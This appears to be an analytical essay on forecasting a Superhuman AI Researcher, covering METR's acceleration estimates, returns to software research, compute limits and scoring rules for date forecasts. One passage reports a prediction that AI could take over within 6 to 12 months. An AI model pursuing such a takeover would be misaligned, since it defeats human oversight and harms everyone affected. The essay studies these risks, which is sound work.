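The fourth method starts from how much AI's usefulness in research rises with each point on the capabilities index. That amount must have been increasing, because AI made little difference for years and now seems to make a large one. Extending the increase in a straight line gives December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate. If AI was no use a year ago, the same gain happened in less time, and the date becomes July 2027.

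In Davidson's toy model, AI reaches superintelligence in around a year, so SAR arrives some time in 2027. However, the model assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which many researchers dispute.

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use either METR's estimate of the pace or figures that Anthropic's staff and models supplied. One team also produced all of them in a few days. If METR's estimate turned out to be 1.3, several of the dates would move later together.

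### Filtering the simulations

The earliest date in the table comes from the AI Futures Model, the project's simulation of the feedback loop. Lifland and colleagues did not change its equations or input ranges, but kept only the simulated paths that matched METR's figure for AI-driven acceleration. The median date for SAR in those paths was February 2027. In a typical path, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation then sped up progress.

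They also tried requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, which made the dates later. Most paths that reach 1.7 in November climb steeply from below 1.2 in May, so this requirement removes the steepest ones. The February date therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI began to help, which nobody measured well at the time.

Filtering also treats the measurement as exact. A forecaster who allows for error would keep every path and give more weight to those on which METR's result was more likely, using Bayes' rule:

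odds after the measurement = odds before × how many times likelier the measurement is on a fast path than on a slow one

Suppose a fast path has an initial probability of 4%, or odds of 4 to 96. If METR's result is 10 times as likely on a fast path as on any other path, the odds become 40 to 96, a probability of 29%.

| How many times likelier the result is on a fast path | Probability of a fast path afterwards |
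|---|---|
| 2.4 | 9% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 17 | 41% |
| 100 | 81% |
| infinitely (filtering) | 100% |

Two of these rows use METR's own ranges. Suppose the overall pace is about twice the old one on a fast path and 1.3 times on a slow one, and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The ratio would be roughly 17 if the confidence interval for the AECI covered all the uncertainty, but it is only about 2.4 if we treat METR's broader range, from 1.3 to 3, as an 80% interval. The second figure is probably too low, because METR's range already includes its staff's earlier doubts that any such acceleration was happening. Still, a ratio of 100 would be hard to defend, because including other companies' models changes the measured result from 1.9 to 1.4.

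The 4% deserves as much suspicion as the measurement, because it came from a model that could be wrong. A forecaster who had allowed for that might have started at 15%, which a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise to 64%. So someone could reasonably end up above 50%, but only by starting well above the model's probability or by trusting the measurement more than METR does.

When an observation falls among a model's most extreme 4% of outcomes, the model may be faulty. Filtering can't reveal that, because it only selects the paths that fit the observation. Here, it selected paths on which AI has the judgement of a median researcher, whereas METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless AI has good judgement but lacks some other skill it needs to work alone. Lifland and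 colleagues looked for a fault in the model and reached no firm conclusion.

Their final forecast is that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, rather than simply the February date. This forecast is more defensible than the filtered result, but it still gives a lot of weight to one redacted assessment.

### Short tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Ten days later, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argued that the companies' records of real work support a different conclusion. Naam used figures that OpenAI published in September and extended in November, and similar ones that Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. They show how often AI completes tasks of different lengths for the companies' own researchers.

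Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Converting capability scores into METR's time horizons gives estimates 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

Much of this gap may come from whose time is measured. METR's comparison, described earlier, found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Dividing 33 by those factors leaves a roughly 2- to 7-fold gap. Naam also acknowledges that a constant gap only delays the forecast date. Even the full 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would be a delay of about 20 months at four months per doubling.

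His argument about growth is therefore more important. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, so the gap was widening. But researchers choose which tasks to give AI, and they probably give it harder ones as it improves. The measured horizon could then stay almost flat while the AI gets much better. Four months is also a short period for estimating a trend.

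OpenAI draws a more optimistic conclusion from its records. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported the same month that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

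This also makes Naam's figures easier to reconcile with METR's. METR found that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant can be useful even if its time horizon is short. Suppose a researcher hands over tasks that would each take 16 minutes, spends four minutes per task writing the request and checking the result, and redoes the one in five that fail. The average task then takes 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 7.2 minutes, so this work goes 2.2 times as fast. If all research work went that much faster, software research would accelerate by a factor of only about 1.2 under Kwa's exponent. Running several agents at once would raise that factor.

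Naam's evidence therefore doesn't refute METR's, but it fits the lower end of METR's range better than the middle. It also weakens forecasts based on time horizons more than it weakens the November revision, which is mostly based on the pace of progress or on uplift. Naam relies little on Anthropic's data because the company has published much less than OpenAI, and he calls its redactions "irresponsible". Anthropic could be ahead of the other two companies, or its staff and benchmarks could be making it look better than it is. Similar task records from Anthropic would help show which explanation is right.

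### How other forecasters moved

TheZvi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, predicts AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to Mother Jones, such short timescales are still an outlier, even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI. Christiano speaks of a "reasonable chance" of disaster, so he may still think it probably won't happen that soon.

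Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also asked for much more and much better concrete evidence. Cotra and Christiano are married, and METR's assessment influenced both of them, so they hardly reached the same conclusion independently.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast only a little, because he had expected something like METR's result from what the companies were already saying, including an estimate of at least 1.5 that Anthropic published with its Opus 5.5 model about six weeks earlier. He thought people who made large changes in November had failed to make smaller ones earlier, and he asked whether their forecasts should be so sensitive to a few points on the AECI chart.

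Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, "but not shocked", to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He thinks the dates have moved in the right direction, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he advises against any plan that fails if superintelligence comes later.

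## Whether faster research would keep getting faster

If AI doubles the pace of AI research but doesn't speed it up further, the forecast dates move earlier by a limited amount, whereas if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, the distribution over dates changes shape. METR's assessment of Anthropic estimated how much faster progress had become by October 2026, but we can't infer from that whether progress will keep getting faster.

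The table compares the two cases for milestones that need different amounts of software progress. In the last column, AI has taken over all the research, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 24% less time than the one before. These figures come from a calculation by Chan and colleagues.

| Progress needed, in years at the old pace | Wait if the pace doubles once | Wait if the loop sustains itself |
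|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 4 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 1.6 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 1.6 years |

If research speed doubles only once, the wait for every milestone halves. An 80% interval of 1.5 to 24 years becomes 9 months to 12 years, and its ends are still a factor of 16 apart. In a self-sustaining loop, however, a milestone that needs 20 years of ordinary progress arrives only about a month after one that needs four years. Forecasters who agree on when the loop starts can therefore give almost the same date for a milestone, even if they disagree widely about how much progress it requires.

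### Estimates of r

The loop sustains itself only if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from the available evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) then gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

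The ranges around those estimates are wide. The chances in the second column assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| 90% credible interval for r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.73 to 2.09 | nearly 3 in 4 |
| 0.38 to 2.71 | a little over 1 in 2 |
| 1.07 to 3.21 | 97% |

All three estimates favour acceleration, but they share several weaknesses. Nobody knows how much effort went into past research, so Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in each subfield as a proxy. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period. Some of the progress attributed to research may have happened only because companies had more chips, in which case r would be lower if the supply of chips were fixed.

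Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools. They also measure the cost of training a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running one. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of that.

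### How fast an explosion could be

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how long a tenfold acceleration would take after full automation. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Chan's co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity.

Their model separates r into two parts. One, λ, measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research at a given moment. The other, β, measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Nine doublings are enough for a tenfold acceleration, and they take

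4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The value of λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues warn that additional researchers duplicate one another's work. If r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months when λ is 1 and 44 months when λ is 0.5. An estimate of r alone can therefore show whether progress would accelerate, but not how suddenly.

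In another respect the calculation is conservative, because it starts from today's pace and assumes no jump when AI takes over. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on a job lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands a leading company now employs. Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. Even if most of the extra labour were wasted, the first doubling could well take less than 4.5 months.

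However, the 17-month figure leaves out any shortage of chips or data. Most of the case against a self-sustaining loop concerns these shortages.

### When researchers multiply but chips do not

A company can quickly copy AI systems that do research, but not the chips they need to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes 20 days, ten for designing and programming experiments and ten for running them. If AI makes the first part a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.1 days, so research goes only about twice as fast. Even unlimited labour would not get the project below ten days, because the experiments would still take that long to run.

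Economists describe this limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With labour L, experimental computing power K and equal weights, a standard formula for research output is

output = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

(At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K.) The table shows what happens when labour grows while computing power stays fixed.

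| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in the 20-day project | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |

If σ is below 1, an explosion driven by extra labour eventually reaches a limit, however high r was when people did the research. Companies also have few chips they could move to experiments from other research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments already used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs the other 10%.

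The main reply is that more and better researchers can get more out of each experiment. They can choose more carefully what to test, stop unpromising runs early and predict the behaviour of a large model from small ones. If these methods cut the experiments' running time in the 20-day project to one day, the project would take 1.1 days and research would go 18 times as fast.

Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but this allows more experiments only if they can stay small. Suppose each experiment has to be 1% of the size of the largest training run. When efficiency rises tenfold, the largest run becomes ten times larger in effective terms, so the experiments must grow too, and the company can run no more of them than before. If experiments of the old size are still informative, it can run ten times as many. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data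 rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest runs, but nobody yet knows whether they must. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

Research by Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that better methods for a model's initial training improved efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only in larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of ones that help at their scale. But researchers may have found so many methods that need larger runs because their companies kept buying chips. With a fixed stock, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the existing scale.

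Limited compute is the best reason to doubt that an explosion would last, but this objection depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well. Even if the objection is right, research could still speed up a lot temporarily, because researchers could get much better at choosing experiments before they reached the limit set by compute.

### Harder ideas and the remaining tasks

Estimates of r already allow for ideas getting harder to find, but they average over many kinds of research. AI may be best at the kinds where improvements run out soonest. Software that uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. If AI can improve only the parts of training that account for half the cost, making those parts free would still leave half the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

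METR has measured how much effort such improvements take, using a contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and each further 1% took people roughly 16 hours of work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from an already highly optimised version and made only small contributions.

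Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went quickly from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems, partly by trying many possibilities that people had not had the patience to try. This is a good argument for a burst of discoveries but a less convincing one for endless acceleration, because trying more possibilities also uses up the easier ideas faster.

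Tasks that AI can't do could also slow the loop. In a theoretical paper, Davidson and three economists found that an explosion could happen despite them if automation spread fast enough through both software and hardware research. But there is no data on which tasks will remain or how much they will matter.

Training time could also be a limit, because the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation lasts about 16 days, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies could repeatedly improve a finished model instead of starting again, but it is unclear how far that can go. Ord argues that the time each cycle of improvement takes is a pivotal and neglected factor. He finds that it is harder for growth to approach infinity at a finite date than recent economic models suggest. An intelligence explosion doesn't require such growth, though, and Ord also finds that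 progress can be faster than exponential without it.

A shortage of data could affect some abilities much more than others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In coding and mathematics, developers avoid the problem by letting models attempt tasks and learn from automatic checks. AI research offers many such tasks, whereas biology often requires slow experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow, easily checked abilities than in broad ones. In that case, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive years before AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything.

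### Two calculations from September

Cunningham and colleagues combined the parts of the loop into a single test. The loop sustains itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

They estimated the returns to research by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both had roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold (a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm). The product exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point adds more than about 15% (1 / 6.5) to research effort.

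Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each point adds by comparing two Anthropic models 16 points apart. The older model gave engineers no clear benefit at its release in February 2025. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that uplift is about 9% per point, which puts the strength of the feedback loop at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" but appeared to be strengthening.

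The result depends heavily on inputs that the researchers call very uncertain. With another estimate they list for software progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required gain falls to about 7% per point and the loop already sustains itself. But a fourfold uplift for engineers does not mean four times as much research effort. If labour provides a third of that effort, the gain is only 3% per point. In a July note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

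Revenue could also make up for a weak software loop. Companies earn more money from better AI, and they can spend it on more chips and data. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, these economic effects need to add only 0.44 to make the whole process self-sustaining. The explosion would be slower, because companies have to obtain and install the chips.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published later in September, estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on Cunningham's scale. His reasons, as Noahpinion summarises them, include the short tasks that AI completes at OpenAI, diminishing returns and the growing cost of each advance. Cunningham's inputs can produce a similar gap. If labour provides a third of research effort, the fourfold uplift leaves the loop about five times too weak,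 and a twofold uplift would leave it about eleven times too weak. Naam's figure is therefore a reasonable reading of the September evidence if one discounts what Anthropic's engineers said about themselves.

### What METR's findings change

A loop can speed up progress permanently without sustaining itself. If the strength is s, each unit of progress brings back s more units, which bring back s² more, and so on. For s below 1, the total is

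1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore eventually doubles the pace of progress, and the pace then levels off. We can reverse this calculation to estimate the loop's strength from METR's figures. The accelerations below come from METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase.

| AI-driven acceleration | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it must become |
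|---|---|---|
| 1.24 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 1.8 times | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
| 2.6 times | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

Naam's estimate is consistent only with the low end of METR's range. A strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would make AI progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, far less than METR thinks most likely. According to Noahpinion, Naam also argued in September that there had been no acceleration, but METR's findings contradict that, at least for Anthropic.

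Cunningham's conclusion is better supported, since even the highest row is below 1. But the loop could still be strong enough now, because the formula assumes that the loop's strength is constant and has had time to take full effect, whereas METR thinks AI contributed much less in late 2025 than it does today. If software had provided half of earlier progress, an overall AI-driven acceleration of 1.8 would require software research to go 2.6 times as fast. That gain averages 6% per ECI point if it came during the latest 16 points, but about 17%, just above the threshold, if it came during the latest six.

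The November evidence therefore supports the claim that the loop is strengthening but leaves open whether its strength has reached 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because delays can hide the feedback and other inputs can speed up progress without it.

### Observations that could separate the two views by late 2027

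The most direct test is to repeat METR's assessment. If AI has given Anthropic a single boost, the company's rate of progress should settle at the new level. If AI had taken over all the research and Chan and colleagues' figures were right, software progress would be about 2.7 times as fast after one more year. METR's confidence interval for the present acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a repeat could probably detect a 2.7-fold increase but would miss a rise of 20%. A steady pace would be weaker evidence against a loop that starts only once automation is complete.

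Anthropic and its competitors would also need to publish how fast their chips, staff and research spending are growing. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Returns are diminishing if spending keeps multiplying while software efficiency improves at a constant rate. A self-sustaining loop becomes much more likely if efficiency starts improving faster without faster growth in spending or chips.

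Companies could measure the gain per ECI point by randomly giving research teams older or newer models. METR's November pilot found a 1.8-fold speed-up on one task between two Anthropic models. If all research sped up by that much, the gain per point would exceed the 15% threshold if the models were less than about four points apart. If labour provides only a third of research effort, they could be at most a little more than one point apart. Trials on whole projects would show which case is more realistic.

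To test the compute objection, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Doubling is too small a change to be informative. With equal weights on labour and compute, twice the labour gives 1.33 times the output if σ is 0.5 and 1.41 times if σ is 1, a difference no survey could detect. With ten times the labour, the figures would be 1.8 and 3.2. An experiment that gave some teams ten times as much AI labour and the same number of chips would be better still, especially if the researchers then checked whether the methods that did best in small experiments also worked in the largest training runs.

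## Scoring a distribution over dates

Forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 will soon be able to compare their forecasts with events. How much anyone learns from this depends on two choices the forecasters can make now: what counts as the SAR's arrival, and how to score a probability distribution against a single date.

### What to fix in advance

A forecast can't be scored unless it specifies the milestone, who will judge whether it has been reached, what evidence counts, the forecast's conditions, and the date it was made. The score has to apply to the forecast as it stood on that date, because someone who postpones their median date by a month every month would otherwise never be shown to be wrong.

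In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt tried to make this checkable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which he wrote around October 2025. Anthropic had described AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, and nobody can test that directly. Greenblatt replaced it with three kinds of work that AI would have to be able to take over:

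- all or nearly all AI research
- the remote part of scientific research at any given company, in most fields
- the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, since he thought "early 2027" most naturally meant the first third of the year. He expected AI research to be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

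The test still does not settle intermediate outcomes. If AI takes over AI research by July 2027 but cannot do most office jobs, the prediction has not come true but is not clearly false.

Greenblatt also couldn't tell what probability Anthropic had in mind. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but in its formal submission the company said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which might mean 25%. He assumed Anthropic meant about 50% and put his own probability at 6%. The table scores each of the three probabilities by its squared difference from the outcome, counting arrival as 1 and non-arrival as 0, so lower scores are better.

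| Stated probability | Score if it arrives in time | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |

If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, Anthropic's score is four times as bad on one reading of its words as on the other.

### A threshold with several crossing dates

A company's own threshold can also be hard to judge, and people already disagree about when Anthropic crossed one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has an early-warning threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In an April 2026 clarification, reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic said it meant doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. At the middle values of Kwa's small model, doubling researchers' productivity makes software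 research only 1.16 times as fast.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, judged from METR's October assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has since declared, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. The company cited the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

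If someone had asked in the spring when Anthropic would cross its threshold, July, October, the date of the filing and "not yet" would all be defensible answers. A forecaster whose interval ended in August would be right or wrong depending on which answer the judge accepted. The case for "not yet" is that Toby Ord thinks part of the rise in Anthropic's scores was a one-off jump from a larger training run, and Rodriguez reports an acceleration of only 1.4 after allowing for this.

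Better measurement wouldn't fully settle this, because the comparison periods differ. The policy refers to AI progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the company's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, so a pace that is double one of these rates may not be double the other.

The wording of a threshold can also change while a forecast is open. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had rewritten two thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the one for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. A forecast about "Anthropic's threshold" should therefore quote the exact wording used.

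An earlier review shows that a verdict can depend on which evidence the judge may use. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. But METR relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report, which counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

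A question about SAR could be resolved by public evidence, which may come months late, or by a judge with inside access, whose reasoning outsiders may be unable to check. The judge still seems better, because a company would probably use SAR internally before the public saw it. A usable question might be whether METR, or another evaluator with similar access, will state by the end of March 2028 that some company had SAR before 1 January 2028. This separates the date of the event from the date of the verdict. The question should also name a fallback in case no evaluator gets access.

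### Four scoring rules

A good scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their actual probabilities, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Many natural-looking rules are not proper, such as one that penalizes the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, someone who believes 60% and says so expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. They would expect only 0.40 if they claimed 100%, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

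The Brier score, already used for "powerful AI", squares the difference instead:

Brier score at date t = (F(t) − o)²

The Brier score for a date t is (F(t) − o)², where F(t) is the stated probability that the milestone arrives by t, and o is 1 if it has arrived by then and 0 if it has not. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, their expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. The score is easy to compute and works even for a forecaster who has published only one probability. But it tests a forecast only at the chosen dates, and it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.01% scores 0.9998, although the second probability was a hundred times smaller.

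The logarithmic score uses the probability density at the date when the milestone arrives:

logarithmic score = ln f(y)

Here y is the actual date, f is the forecaster's density, and a higher score is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the rule to a 1952 paper by Good, who described the intelligence explosion thirteen years later. The rule strongly rewards putting probability on the right date. But it ignores the probabilities given to all other dates, as *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) points out. A forecaster who expected the milestone a month too early may therefore score no better than one who expected it decades too early.

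The logarithmic score is minus infinity for anyone who gave the actual date zero probability. The organisers of a flu-forecasting contest avoided this by making −10 the lowest possible score, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the rule is then no longer proper. Forecasters can reduce any probability below about 0.005% to zero and move it elsewhere without lowering their score. The logarithmic score also needs a full curve, so anyone scoring a forecaster who published three percentiles has to guess the rest.

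The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score added up over every date:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. The CRPS is in years, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single date, it equals the size of the error, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) explains, so a forecast of 2030 scores 3 if the milestone arrives in 2033. A forecast gets credit for putting probability close to the right date. However, the CRPS can be quite lenient towards extreme misses, according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022).

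The CRPS also becomes infinite if the forecaster gives any chance to "never". *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) states that the CRPS is strictly proper only for distributions with a finite mean, and any chance of "never" makes the mean infinite. With a 5% chance of "never", the forecast stays 0.05 short of certainty forever, which adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the score for every year after the milestone arrives. Stopping the sum at a fixed date such as 2100 solves the problem. If the milestone arrived in 2030, the 5% would then add less than 0.2.

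Published AI forecasts often consist of little more than a median and an 80% interval, and the interval score needs only the interval. If it runs from l to u and the milestone arrives at y,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the score is the interval's width in years plus ten times the number of years by which the milestone falls outside it. Lower is better. The factor of ten means forecasters do best by stating their true percentiles. Moving the upper end a year later always adds one point for width, but it removes up to ten points of penalty if the milestone arrives after the original end. This lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such a late arrival is above 10%, so the best upper end is the 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 10th.

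The interval score does not assess the median. An interval without an upper end also has infinite width, so forecasts that include "never" again need a cut-off date. Forecasters who publish several intervals can combine them in a weighted interval score, which approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows.

### The scores compared

Suppose two people made forecasts at the start of 2026. The narrow forecast has an 80% interval from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2029, and the wide one from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2050. Each forecast puts 10% on 2026, spreads 80% evenly over its interval, and spreads the last 10% evenly over the twenty years after the interval. Each cell gives the narrow forecast's score, then the wide one's.

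| Scoring rule | Arrives in 2028 | Arrives in 2031 | Arrives in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for arrival by 2030 | 0.01 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.04 | 0.82 / 0.04 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −0.9 / −3.4 | −5.3 / −3.4 | −5.3 / −3.4 |
| CRPS | 0.3 / 6.3 | 2.3 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
| Interval score | 2 / 23 | 22 / 23 | 62 / 23 |

All four rules favour the narrow forecast if the milestone arrives in 2028 and the wide one if it arrives in 2035. If it arrives in 2031, the narrow forecast has a much better CRPS and a slightly better interval score, because it missed by only two years and most of its probability was close to the right date. It does far worse on the other two rules, because it gave that particular date very little probability and gave arrival by 2030 a probability close to 1. People should choose the rule before the event, because afterwards each forecaster can pick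 one that favours their own forecast.

We can apply the interval score, where lower is better, to the August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder (AC). Lifland's 80% interval runs from June 2027 to October 2070, so he scores about 43 if AC arrives within it. Kokotajlo's runs from January 2027 to April 2030, so he scores about 3, plus ten for each year after April 2030 that AC takes to arrive. Kokotajlo would therefore get the better score if AC arrived any time before April 2034, including the four years after his interval ends.

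### When the event has not happened

Until a milestone arrives, its date is a censored outcome: we know only that it lies in the future. We can still score the probability the forecaster gave to "not yet":

logarithmic score so far = ln(1 − F(t))

Suppose a forecaster who expects early arrival gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and one who expects late arrival gave it 10%. If it has not arrived by then, the early forecaster scores ln 0.5 = −0.69 and the late one scores ln 0.9 = −0.11. Suppose each then repeats their own probability every year until the milestone arrives. The table shows their running totals, early forecaster first.

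| End of | Still not arrived | Arrived during that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −0.69 / −0.11 | −0.69 / −2.30 |
| 2027 | −1.39 / −0.21 | −1.39 / −2.41 |
| 2028 | −2.08 / −0.32 | −2.08 / −2.51 |
| 2029 | −2.77 / −0.42 | −2.77 / −2.62 |

The late forecaster leads in every row of the middle column, and the lead keeps growing. Yet if the milestone arrives in 2026, 2027 or 2028, the early forecaster scores better. Before arrival, forecasters can lose points only for probability they put on dates that have passed, so whoever put the least there is ahead. Someone who puts all their probability on "never" has a perfect score of zero until the milestone arrives, and minus infinity from then on. The CRPS has the same bias, because until arrival it only adds up F(x)².

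The logarithmic score still favors honest forecasts in expectation. A person who believes the probability is 50% expects a score of −0.69 from reporting 50% and −1.20 from reporting 10%, because the milestone would arrive half the time and the 10% forecast would then score badly. The problem is treating the interim totals as a ranking. A forecaster who cares about their reputation in the meantime has a reason to give later dates than they believe, and so does one who thinks nobody will check scores after an intelligence explosion.

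One correction is to treat the interim result as limited evidence. Non-arrival by the end of 2026 was 1.8 times as likely on the late forecast as on the early one (0.9 / 0.5), so someone who trusted both forecasters equally should now give the late one 64% of their trust. Arrival would have been five times as likely on the early forecast, and the early forecaster would then have received 83%. A year without arrival is therefore weaker evidence than an arrival, though the evidence from several such years adds up.

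Forecasters can also agree on intermediate milestones for which the two views predict different results. Anthropic had published few, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. On that path, AI would make research engineers at the company 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September, and would do all or nearly all research engineering by December. Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look much like March 2026 on the faster path. With such milestones, the predictions of the forecaster with the later date can also fail early, if progress is faster than he expected.

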